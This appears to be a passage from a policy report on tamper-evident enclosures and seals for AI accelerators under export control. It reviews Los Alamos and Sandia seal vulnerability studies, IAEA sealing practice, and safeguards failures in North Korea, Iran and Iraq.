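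Products made for this market may need changes to suit export control. An AI company guarding its own models wants the alarm to work, so it can be trusted to reset the enclosure after a repair. A front company able to reset the enclosure could open it, take out the accelerators and then reset it. Staat and colleagues list easy resetting as an advantage of their radio system, but in an export scheme somebody other than the owner would have to control the reset.

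### Heat, cables and repairs

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to escape through the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, which don't have this problem.

Petrie and Aarne describe two places to put the enclosure's boundary. It can run between the chip and its cold plate, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or around both, where the coolant has to cross it. Air cooling needs openings, which they suggest filling with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The sealed loop leaves fewer openings, but a leak in it would be hard to repair.

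Power and network cables must cross the boundary too. If the enclosure also has to keep data secret or prove how the owner uses the accelerator, all data leaving it must be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between an H100 and its neighbours would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11 per cent, though dedicated circuits could do the work instead. The memory figure is a good reason to keep the memory inside the boundary. An enclosure that only has to show whether anyone has removed the accelerators could leave most of the traffic unencrypted, as long as the chips sign their answers.

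Repairs may be the hardest problem. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open the enclosure after the factory closes it, but accelerators fail, and the more of them an enclosure holds, the sooner one will need attention. They suggest including spares so that the machine can keep running after a few failures. This is easier in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip is part of a grid and a failed chip disrupts the routes around it. Spares are also expensive, and they sit idle until another accelerator fails.

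### Batteries and false alarms

A cover with active sensors needs power from the day the factory closes it, through weeks on ships and perhaps months in a warehouse. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the enclosure, or special freight with constant power, like refrigerated transport for food. They also propose two layers of batteries. If somebody removed the outer battery, the inner one would trigger the tamper response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance.

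It's not obvious what an enclosure should do when its last battery runs down. If it does nothing, it is unprotected from then on, but if it erases its keys, a server that an honest distributor stored for too long can no longer prove its identity. Staat and colleagues hold that even a temporary loss of power must count as a loss of integrity, because somebody could have tampered with the monitoring system in the meantime. A data centre that applied this rule without backup batteries could lose the keys of every server in a single power cut.

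False alarms are a similar problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a rate that looks negligible for one chip could disrupt work in a cluster of thousands. The harm from each alarm depends on how the enclosure responds. Destroying the accelerator is permanent, but if the enclosure only erases a signing key, the manufacturer could inspect the server and issue a new key. The server would be unable to prove its identity for some weeks in the meantime.

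Owners may also fear that a foreign government could set off the response on purpose. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no remote command could reach them. That should reassure a buyer about this circuit, but not about any licensing rules that the guarantee processor enforces.

### When the chip does not need the key

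Erasing a chip's signing key, like revoking its certificate, leaves the chip able to compute. A smuggler who cuts open the enclosure in Shenzhen loses only a proof of identity, which the new owner didn't want anyway.

Petrie and Aarne accept this and propose making the chip depend on the key. The manufacturer could encrypt the chip's firmware, or the finely tuned settings it needs to run properly, so that only the enclosure's key unlocks them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some hardware security modules already erase a key they need to start up.

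The weakness, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, is that every chip of a model uses the same firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, it would work on every stolen chip of that model. Settings that differed from chip to chip would be better, since those copied from one chip would not work on another, but a smuggler who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could work out the right settings for each chip.

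The surest response to an opened enclosure is to damage the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a destructive voltage through it, and antifuses, tiny one-way switches spread across the die that permanently change its wiring. They also mention a thin layer of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits. Antifuses have to be part of the chip's design, so they cannot help with the H200s already on the market. Capacitors could be added to existing boards, but the buyer would then be paying about $35,000 for an accelerator fitted with a circuit designed to destroy it.

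Erasing the key may still be enough against a front company that wants to keep buying, because a server it has opened can no longer sign for an inspector. Ansari argues that hardware governance should aim to expose tampering in this way rather than to make enclosures unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get through the best enclosures available today, but they can't say what it would cost per device.

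## Testing seals before relying on them

The surest way to learn how much time and money it takes to defeat a seal is to have somebody try. A vulnerability assessment is an authorised attempt to find and demonstrate weaknesses in a security device or in the way people use it. US national laboratories have assessed hundreds of seals since the early 1990s. They have published defeat times, costs and success rates but withheld most of the methods.

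### The Los Alamos results

The Los Alamos team's seal studies began in 1995 with *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, by Johnston, Garcia and Kevin Grace. They examined 79 passive seals and found a quick, low-tech way to defeat each one.

A year later Johnston and Garcia reported on 94 seal designs, 91 of them passive and 3 electronic. Adhesive tapes were the largest group, with 28 designs, followed by metal cable seals, with 18. The team defeated all 94, demonstrating between one and three defeats per design and 132 in total. A practised person working alone needed 4.3 minutes on average. The quickest defeat took 3 seconds and the slowest 125 minutes. Equipment, supplies and outside services cost between $0.15 and $750, with an average of $56, and one person could easily carry everything.

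Paying more for a seal hardly improved its security. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Each extra dollar of price added less than a second to that time. More expensive seals did cost somewhat more to defeat (a correlation of 0.31), but only about 50 cents more for each extra dollar. The buyer also pays the extra dollar for every seal, whereas an attacker can reuse most of the tools.

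The next large study, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), covers the 289 defeats on 198 designs mentioned earlier. Its summary calls the 198 seals "additional", but 198 is probably a running total that includes the earlier 94. Adding the two would give 292, more than the 244 that the team later said it had studied closely.

The figures for 244 designs come from Johnston's *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (2006). Again, the team defeated every design.

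| | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 94 | 244 |
| Attacks | 132 | 393 |
| What the averages cover | Every attack | The fastest attack on each design |
| Mean time | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time | Not given | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost | $56 | $78 |
| Median cost | Not given | $5 |
| Correlation of time with price | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The later average in the table leaves out the slower attacks on each design, so it would be lower even if seals had not changed. The table therefore doesn't show that seals became three times easier to defeat in ten years. The medians are more informative. Half the designs were defeated in 43 seconds or less, and half required no more than $5 worth of tools and supplies.

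These times cover only the work at the container and exclude practice and preparation, as Johnston noted in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), a talk to a US-Russian working group. The team took a median of only 12 minutes to think of an attack that eventually worked, but often needed much longer to become good at it.

Johnston writes in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (*American Scientist*, 2006) that half of the 244 seal designs were in use for critical, high-security purposes, and that 46 of the 244, or 19 per cent, were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. None of those 46 required a sophisticated attack to defeat.

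Electronic seals did no better than mechanical ones. The 1996 study included only three, too few to conclude much, but later studies included more. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, wrote that high-tech electronic seals were often easier to defeat than many cheap mechanical ones. In 2006, Johnston made the milder claim that electronic seals, as then designed and used, were not substantially better. He gives two reasons: electronic seals have more parts to attack, and inspectors trust the electronic reader too much, sometimes accepting its result when the seal is visibly damaged. An inspector who checks accelerators by watching for a green tick on a screen could make the same mistake.

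The team later moved to Argonne National Laboratory. By the time of the laboratory's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012), the team had assessed more than 1,000 security and safeguards devices, systems and programmes, including locks, voting machines and medical devices as well as seals.

### How the team decided that a seal had failed

A defeat has to fool an inspector, but the team rarely had inspectors to test. Johnston gives the basis for counting each of the 393 attacks as a success:

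| Basis for the judgment | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the seal's users or inspectors | 7% |
| Informal tests, in which they examined attacked seals | 7% |
| They watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work | 22% |
| They heard a briefing and were convinced | 30% |
| The team's own judgment, with no user available | 34% |

Only about 28 attacks went through the most rigorous kind of test, and about 134 are supported only by the assessors' own claims. When a user concedes after a briefing that an attack would work, that is some evidence, because the admission is inconvenient for the user, but the inspectors might still have noticed the attack. It is fairer to say that the team found a plausible attack on every seal than that it fooled every seal's inspectors.

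The blind tests are biased in the other direction. Johnston and Garcia report that security managers often send their best inspectors, who are unusually alert because they know they are being tested. An attack that gets past them would probably succeed more often in routine inspections.

Even experts who are looking for tampering can fail to detect it. Johnston and Warner report in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that about 70 tamper-detection specialists at a 2006 conference on seals did statistically no better than random guessing when asked which food and drug packages had been tampered with. An undergraduate had prepared the packages using simple tools. Shop packaging is weaker than a good security seal, but the specialists were better qualified than most inspectors.

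### Durable seals and revealing seals

Sandia looked at seals from the buyer's side. The Department of Energy wanted to know which seals to use on containers of nuclear material, and Horton and Waddoups (1993), in *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report*, describe a survey that found 11 types at 18 facilities. They peeled, pulled, dropped, shook and scraped a selection of adhesive and loop seals, and also exposed them to solvents, humidity and temperatures of up to 35°C. They then ranked the materials in each test, with 1 as the best:

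| Adhesive seal | Rank in the seven durability columns | Rank for tamper resistance | Sum of all ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylar (a tough polyester film) | 1 in each | 3 | 10 |
| Vinyl | 2 or 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Paper | 2 or 3 | 2 | 20 |

A buyer who looked only at the sum would choose the seal that was worst at revealing tampering. Horton and Waddoups noted this conflict and explained that mylar is a weaker seal because it is durable, while vinyl and paper deform or fall apart when tampered with. They still preferred mylar because all three types were acceptable for their intended setting. They withheld the vulnerability results as too sensitive to publish, so readers cannot tell from the ranks whether mylar was slightly or much worse than vinyl.

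The surface under a seal also made a large difference. Mylar seals are meant to leave a printed pattern behind when someone peels them off. They left 70 to 85 per cent of it on stainless steel and 45 to 65 per cent on enamel paint, but only 10 to 25 per cent on polyethylene. A label that works well on a steel server case may therefore be a poor choice for a plastic shipping crate.

Price again did not reliably predict tamper resistance. A 59-cent cable seal ranked first among the loop seals, ahead of a $1.15 seal and a $3.11 padlock-type seal, though the cheapest, at 11 cents, ranked last. Four products are far too few to prove anything, but the ranking fits what Los Alamos found. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper-indicating devices and safeguards seals evaluation test report. Volume 2* applied the same two criteria, durability and tamper resistance, to other seals, including fibre-optic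 loops.

Horton and Waddoups also suggested a label containing tiny capsules of dye that would burst and permanently stain it if anyone tampered with it. Sandia has since built a prototype based on a similar idea. According to an article published by DSIAC, a US defence information centre, the prototype's material "bruises", so an inspector should be able to see damage easily without special equipment.

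A seal's durability and tamper resistance mean little until someone has specified what the seal is for. Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory evaluated seals for one site, the Mayak storage facility for Russian nuclear material, against requirements that the parties had already agreed. Evaluating a seal for accelerators in this way would first require deciding how many years it must last in hot exhaust air, who may open the server for repairs and how many minutes an inspector will have at each rack.

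### How a vulnerability assessment works

Tests of strength or durability are useful, but Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, insists that they are not vulnerability assessments. His team's procedure has 12 steps, which amount to this:

1. Find out how people really use the seal, by talking to the staff who handle it as well as to managers and manufacturers.
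2. Experiment with it and collect ideas for attacks, without criticising any of them at this point.
3. Rank the ideas, develop the most promising ones part of the way and judge whether they are feasible.
4. Devise countermeasures.
5. Perfect the attacks and demonstrate them.
6. Test both the attacks and the countermeasures rigorously.

Sponsors rarely pay for the last two stages, so many assessments end with a list of recommended improvements that nobody has tried to defeat.

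Testing seals calls for people who enjoy finding loopholes. The Los Alamos team included physicists, technicians, an artist, an industrial psychologist and a former car-body repairer. It identified at least 105 types of attack. Some exploit weaknesses in the records, the seal reader or the way staff fit the seal, so an assessment of the seal alone would miss them.

Failed attacks on a seal, however many, don't prove that it has no weaknesses. Johnston compares a vulnerability assessment to an IQ test, because nobody "passes" either. He thinks an assessment that finds no weaknesses should be repeated. Assessors stop when their time or money runs out, and Johnston and Garcia point out that the best attack may still be undiscovered. They want dozens or even hundreds of sample seals, but clients have often given them only one and asked for it back undamaged.

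Skilled assessors don't represent everyone who might attack a seal. Los Alamos defeated all 94 designs it tested, but we can't infer from this that every smuggler would succeed, or how many would try. A beginner would probably be slower and clumsier, but real opponents may have no deadline, and a front company can practise on its own sealed servers.

Assessors' independence matters as much as their skill. Johnston and Garcia complain that manufacturers and other supporters of a product often assess it themselves and tend to find few problems. They want every report to state who did the work, any conflicts of interest, how many attacks the assessors developed, what inside information they had, and how much time and money each attack took to devise and carry out. They also recommend a summary without sensitive details, so that outsiders can judge how thorough the assessors were. BIS could ask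 for such a summary before endorsing any scheme for accelerators, and publish it without helping smugglers.

Manufacturers also tend to request an assessment when the seal is already in production, too late to change the design. A countermeasure can create new weaknesses, so the improved seal needs another assessment, which it seldom gets. Finding a flaw after manufacture would be much more expensive for a feature built into a chip than for a label, since the fix may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

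### Small changes and informed inspectors

The team found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60 per cent of its 393 attacks, and feasible but more difficult ones to another 27 per cent. Some involve small modifications to the seal, but more often the user has to change how staff install or inspect it.

Johnston writes that most inspectors have no genuine seal to compare with the one they are examining. His team copied clay seal impressions using materials available thousands of years ago, and volunteers who tried to tell the copies from the originals were wrong almost a third of the time. The copies were on average 7.5 or 9.5 per cent too small, depending on the material, but this was hard to notice without an original beside them. Giving each inspector a set of reference samples would be cheap compared with any of the electronic schemes proposed for accelerators.

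Johnston and Garcia also believe that tamper detection would improve dramatically if inspectors knew the most likely attacks and looked for them. Their professional opinion is plausible, but they did not measure the improvement. The training they propose includes practice on seals that have already been attacked, and many organisations will not pay for that.

The 2002 study found that users almost never adopted the cheap, simple changes that would have helped. In Johnston and Garcia's experience, a worried security manager typically asks whether the problem can be fixed, relaxes on hearing that it can, and does nothing more. An export scheme could make these changes a condition of using the seal.

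### Seals that store a secret

An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the damage or replace the seal with a copy. The Los Alamos team instead proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret and erase it when someone opens the container. An inspector who finds the right secret can conclude that nobody has opened the container.

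*New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, describes a prototype called the Time Trap, which sits inside the container and cost about $8 in parts. It uses a secret key to calculate a new two-letter code every minute. When a sensor detects that the container is open, the seal erases the key and permanently displays the time and that minute's code. An inspector who opens the container should see the current time and the correct code. If somebody opened it earlier, the display will show the earlier time, and without the key the intruder cannot work out the code the inspector will expect later.

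Each of the two letters comes from a set of 13, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible codes, and a single guess has a 0.59 per cent chance of being right. That may be too high for one valuable crate, but it would seriously hinder someone faking the codes for a whole warehouse. Someone guessing the codes for 100 servers would get fewer than one right on average. A four-byte secret would reduce the chance to about 1 in 4.3 billion per guess.

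The same code can show whether the inspector did the work. If headquarters knows the right answer and the inspector doesn't, a correct report is evidence that the inspector looked. This would be useful for accelerators, because a smuggler might find bribing an inspector cheaper than defeating a seal.

The key-erasing enclosures described above use the same principle. Petrie and Aarne's "all OK" signal also resembles Town Crier monitoring, an older Los Alamos proposal in which the expected signal is secret.

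Johnston and Warner list several drawbacks of anti-evidence seals, including battery life, false alarms, the management of secrets and the possibility of getting past the sensors. No electronic seal can reliably tell a dead battery from tampering. Johnston and Warner also complain that hardly anyone is interested in better seals. The claim that anti-evidence seals are much more secure comes from their inventors, and by their own standards someone else ought to test it.

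### Replies from makers and users

The team didn't name the products it defeated. A Los Alamos National Laboratory press release says the researchers would not freely share their methods, but makers and users were welcome to contact them. Withholding these details was responsible, but it left buyers unable to find out which seal had failed in three seconds. Manufacturers had little incentive to tell them. Johnston says manufacturers avoid publicising even countermeasures, because these draw attention to a product's weaknesses and might harm sales.

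Some users asked whether seals were worth using at all. Johnston answers that a modest seal used with great care can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly.

Users also reply, reasonably, that they don't rely on a seal by itself. The Energy Department's sealed containers generally stood in vaults under a two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present and watch each other whenever the vault is open. Horton and Waddoups found that none of the three adhesive types could be defeated under those conditions. This doesn't contradict the Los Alamos results, because the person in those tests worked alone and unobserved. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that seals are often one layer among fences, guards and alarms, and that the combined effect is extraordinarily hard to analyse.

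The reply is much weaker for accelerators in a front company's warehouse, because the company also controls the other layers. A second person is a safeguard only if the two would not collude. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that two men moved the stickers together. BIS would need some layers that the buyer does not control, such as cameras that report to an outside body or records kept by someone other than the seller.

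### From seals to accelerators

A server in the EarthMade order cost about $280,000, which is 5,000 times the average cost of defeating a seal in the 1996 study and more than 370 times the highest. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, which barely changes the comparison. Labour would not deter a smuggler much either. At 4.3 minutes each, one practised person could defeat the seals on 1,000 servers, worth $280 million in total, in about 72 hours. Even at 125 minutes each, the work would take roughly one person-year.

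The high price of a server would give a smuggler ample motive to defeat a seal of the kinds tested in 1996, but this comparison does not show how strong any modern design is. Most of the 94 seals were tapes, cables, bolts and plastic fastenings, and their failure is no evidence about a key inside a die or a cover that generates its own key. The $56 also excludes research and labour, which would probably be the main costs of attacking a chip.

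The setting may matter more than the age of the designs. Johnston and colleagues distinguish guarding one's own nuclear material from monitoring a treaty, where the suspected cheat owns the building and the inspectors are absent most of the time. They call treaty monitoring a "backwards security problem" and say that few if any seals take into account an installer with a hidden agenda. Johnston (2001) similarly found in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that few seals seemed to be designed with disarmament in mind. Accelerators pose the same problem whenever the owner's technicians open a server for repair and fit the new seal themselves. A seal that has performed well in a company's own warehouses would need to be tested again under those conditions.

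Johnston and colleagues also warn about inventory tags such as radio-frequency labels. Organisations buy them to count stock, where nobody is trying to cheat, but gradually come to treat them as security devices. The team found the tags easy to copy or move to another object. A data centre might sensibly use them to track its servers, but BIS should not accept the resulting list as proof that the servers are there.

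The designers themselves ran most of the published tests described so far on the electronic identities proposed for AI chips, including Tee and Happel's fingerprints. Among enclosures, the same is true of Staat and colleagues' radio system.

Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 comes closer to outside scrutiny, but they do not measure how long a device key would resist extraction. The attack on AMD's servers was independent but targeted a related technology. None of this work gives a time and cost for defeating an AI chip's identity that could be compared with the Los Alamos figures for seals.

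Petrie and Aarne want outside assessors to test their enclosure. The assessors would need many samples and would have to destroy some of them, which would cost more with accelerators than with plastic seals. Fifty accelerators at about $35,000 each would cost $1.75 million, roughly the price of six servers in the EarthMade order. Many of the fifty could be replaced with defective chips, because an enclosure can be tested without a working accelerator inside.

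## Applying and verifying seals: the IAEA's practice

Even a seal that does well in testing depends on the people who fit it, record it and check it later. The IAEA has been applying and checking seals for longer, and on a larger scale, than any export-control agency. It seals nuclear material under safeguards agreements, which let its inspectors check that a State uses the material only for peaceful purposes. Since the 1960s its standard passive seal has been the cap seal, a coin-sized piece of copper and brass that holds a loop of wire closed.

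### The life of a cap seal

Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, describes how inspectors use the seal, and Heidi Smartt, a researcher at Sandia, explained to Nuclear Engineering International how the IAEA gives each one an identity. A cap seal goes through these steps:

1. Before issuing the seal, IAEA staff put solder inside it, scratch the solder and photograph the result.
2. An inspector takes the seal to the site, passes a wire around the item and through the seal, and snaps the cap onto the base. Nobody can reuse the seal after that.
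3. The inspector records which seal is on which item, and where.
4. Months or years later, an inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the whole seal back to headquarters in Vienna. If the item is to stay sealed, it gets a new seal.
5. A laboratory checks the returned seal for radioactivity.
6. Staff open the seal, compare the marks inside with the photograph and look for signs of tampering.

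The scratches differ from seal to seal and are hidden while the seal is closed. To copy them, a forger would have to open the seal or obtain the photograph.

This works only if the IAEA also controls its stock of seals and its records. Someone who could take a blank seal and swap a photograph in the archive wouldn't need to copy the original seal. The IAEA also needs to guard or destroy used seals, because they would give a forger genuine parts to practise on.

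The main drawback of the cap seal is that the inspector cannot finally determine on site whether someone has tampered with it. Smartt says that the materials cost perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes up about two members of staff. If those two people handled all of the roughly 17,000 passive seals the IAEA verified in 2021, and each worked 1,700 hours, they had about 12 minutes per seal. They look at the seal, feel it and judge whether anything about it worries them, which Smartt calls "relatively subjective".

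### Replacing the cap seal

In 2020 the IAEA set out about 40 requirements for a successor. It wanted clearer signs of tampering, a better unique identity and a seal that inspectors could verify on site. It presented the result, the field verifiable passive seal, in 2022. The seal has aluminium and polycarbonate parts etched with unique patterns. It has no battery and needs no maintenance.

Inspectors read the seal with a handheld device that has a special lens and light. When they attach a seal, they enter its location and take three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. At the next visit they photograph the seal again and compare the pictures. The IAEA says the device also automatically records who attached or checked each seal, where and when, which staff used to track by hand. For accelerators, such a record would also show whether an auditor had visited every rack.

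The changeover has been slow. The IAEA planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023. In July 2024 it reported that it was starting to replace the old seal, and its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (August 2025) still described the replacement as gradual. Neither report gives the number of new seals in use.

According to these accounts, the IAEA redesigned the seal because examining the old one was subjective and using it caused delays and work. They mention no successful attack, but there may have been one. The Los Alamos team defeated dozens of seals used in nuclear safeguards but did not name them, so it is unclear whether the cap seal was among them. The old seal's age was a good reason to change it anyway, since an opponent who has had half a century to study a seal probably knows it well.

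The new seal may have weaknesses of its own. The IAEA intends that nobody should be able to replicate or replace the seal's etched parts undetected, but it gives no defeat time or cost from an independent test. Such a test would be useful because, by Bauder's principle, people can copy any pattern made to a specified design. A project member says the seal reader makes tampering "immediately obvious", but the reader could also encourage the over-reliance that Johnston saw with electronic seals.

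Sandia has kept working on another way to make the examination less subjective. Its "bruising" prototype contains coloured beads soaked in a chemical that turns brown when damage lets oxygen in. The stain can appear within an hour and is very easy to see within a day, and the researchers say the reaction is irreversible. The random mixture of colours also identifies the seal. The IAEA is not a customer. A manufacturer would have to assemble the seals in an oxygen-free atmosphere, which could add to the cost. The seals might suit data centres because an ordinary security camera could reveal the darkening long before the next inspection.

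### Fibre-optic and electronic seals

The IAEA also uses more expensive seals. The prices below are rough figures that the Sandia researchers gave Nuclear Engineering International.

| Seal | How the IAEA verifies it | What it adds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Staff examine it in Vienna | The basic loop seal | About $1 in materials |
| Field verifiable | An inspector photographs it on site | An answer during the visit | Not given |
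| Cobra (fibre-optic) | An inspector photographs the light pattern from its loop | An identity in the loop itself | About $100 |
| Electronic | An inspector reads its stored log | The time of each opening | Up to a few thousand dollars |

A Cobra seal has a bundle of plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade inside it cuts some of the fibres at random. Light passes only through the uncut fibres, forming a pattern that differs from seal to seal. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares the photograph with a new one at the next visit. Anyone who cut and rejoined the bundle would have to restore the same pattern.

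An electronic seal monitors the light in a fibre loop and logs the time whenever the loop opens or closes. The plant's staff can therefore open and reclose a container for legitimate work without an inspector present. An inspector can later compare the log with the plant's records.

The IAEA has begun replacing its older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four States by mid-2025. Engineers finished designing a wireless version in 2024. The seal uses asymmetric (paired-key) cryptography, as chips do for attestation, so the host State can check the seal's data without being able to forge them.

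A log of openings would be useful for accelerators because technicians have to open servers for repairs. A $3,000 electronic seal would cost about 1 per cent as much as a $280,000 server. But the log would not show what a technician did while the case was open. If a server was open for 40 minutes and the repair record mentions a broken fan, the inspector still has to check whether the eight accelerators are the same ones as before.

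### The scale of the work

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, a figure that apparently covers all types, including the 17,000 passive ones. The table's 2023 figures come from the IAEA, and its 2024 figures come from the agency's *Annual Report 2024*.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Seals verified | 26,000 | About 25,800, including other containment systems |
| Verification activities in the field | 3,136 | More than 3,150 |
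| Nuclear facilities and other locations | 1,367 | More than 1,380 |
| IAEA surveillance cameras | 1,376 | 1,359 |
| Facilities sending data remotely | 165 | 167 |

This averages only about 19 seals per location. Inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, so they verified fewer than two seals per field day. Most of their time must have gone to other work, such as measuring material and checking records.

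A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. With one seal on each server, checking them all in a single visit would mean verifying almost half as many seals as the IAEA does worldwide in a year. If each seal took 12 minutes to examine, as cap seals do, the visit would require 2,500 hours of work, or about a year and a half for one person.

The IAEA's safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023 and a budget of €190 million, including voluntary contributions. The administration has requested more than that for BIS, $450 million, but this would have to pay for all of the bureau's licensing and enforcement, most of which is unrelated to inspecting chips.

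At some nuclear storage sites, the IAEA uses a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a defined area, instead of sealing each container. It authorised the system in 2023 and had installed it at five facilities in four States by the end of 2024. A curtain around a row of data centre racks would replace hundreds of seals, but it would work less well because technicians may need to reach the racks every day, whereas people seldom need to enter a store of spent nuclear fuel. Each visit would trigger an alert that somebody had to explain.

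### Why the Agency never relies on seals alone

A seal saves inspectors from repeating a measurement. If they measured the fuel in a cask last year and the seal shows that nobody has opened the cask since, they don't need to measure it again. The IAEA uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for unbroken assurance that an item is still what it was when inspectors last verified it. That assurance has to start with a measurement of what is being sealed.

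Inspectors also check each State's accounts. In its simplest form, the calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be innocent, since powder sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, so statisticians compare it with the expected error. The IAEA routinely evaluates the accounts of every plant that processes loose material such as powder or gas and handles more than one "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb.

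Accelerators should be easier to account for because people can count them. A company that starts with 2,000, receives 600 and returns 40 should have exactly 2,560. But the count is useful only if the inspector can tell a working accelerator from a dummy. The accounts of Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, could have balanced if the auditors had counted every replica as a server.

To prevent this kind of mistake, the IAEA measures what is in the containers. At the end of 2024 it had 1,170 systems for testing material without damaging it. One type detects the faint glow of spent fuel underwater. The IAEA also collected 582 samples that year to check States' accounts. For accelerators, the nearest equivalent is to run the chip and have it sign a message.

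A broken seal shows that someone opened a container, but a camera may show who did it and what they took out. Inspectors also put seals on the IAEA's own equipment, including cameras, to reveal tampering. At some sites the IAEA uses two containment and surveillance systems together so that it still has evidence if one fails. It recently approved this arrangement for a fuel store in Brazil. Image-recognition software now does part of the work of reviewing the pictures, and the IAEA has authorised it at seven facilities in Canada.

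The combination has been most useful in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities. The 2025 IAEA report says cameras, unattended monitors and remote data collection played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge there. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna also credited inspectors' work on the ground with enabling the IAEA to reach a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine in 2025. However, Ukraine's government wanted the system to work, whereas an owner with something to hide could unplug the equipment.

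### Failures that better seals would not have prevented

The best-known failures of safeguards do not involve forged seals, and they show how safeguards can fail even when every seal works. They are only weak evidence that nobody has forged a seal, since a successful forgery would not appear in the record.

In two cases, a State removed the seals openly. North Korea had frozen work at its Yongbyon nuclear site under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In December 2002, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The site held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which North Korea could extract plutonium. In January 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and in February the IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea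 tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals, in the presence of inspectors, to resume work on uranium enrichment. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council the following month, and in July the Council first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Years of sanctions and negotiations followed, including a 2015 agreement that limited the programme for a time. By June 2025 Iran had nevertheless accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), which is close to weapons grade.

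In both cases, the broken seals were immediately clear without microscopic examination, and nobody disputed them, but the response depended on what other governments were willing to do. BIS would face a smaller version of this problem if a buyer reported that its seals were broken. It should decide beforehand how it would respond, for example whether it would stop the next shipment.

The IAEA's seals did not cover Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the fuel at Iraq's declared research reactors while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the war.

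The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. It was in force in 144 States by June 2025. An export scheme would have a similar gap if it covered only new accelerators or only the warehouses that buyers chose to declare. For example, an H200 sold before the scheme began would have no seal.

The IAEA can also lose access to material it has already checked. In February 2021 it lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and it can no longer say how many Iran has. Centrifuges resemble accelerators more than most things under safeguards, since factories make them in large numbers and people can move them. Once inspectors had stopped following production, they could not use the seals on machines they already knew about to work out how many others existed.

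The larger loss followed the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which Israel began on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks started and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the other 8 kg was an estimate. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, so the next check was overdue by the end of July.

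In November, the IAEA (2025) reported that Iran had since let inspectors into many of the undamaged facilities but not the damaged ones. By June 2026 the IAEA acknowledged that it had lost continuity of knowledge over all previously declared material at those damaged sites. It could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

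Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November 2026.

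Some of the seals on the missing uranium may still be intact, and they could help establish what happened to the containers if inspectors find them. Until then the seals are useless, because a passive seal cannot help anyone find its container. A seal on a server in an unknown data centre has the same limitation.

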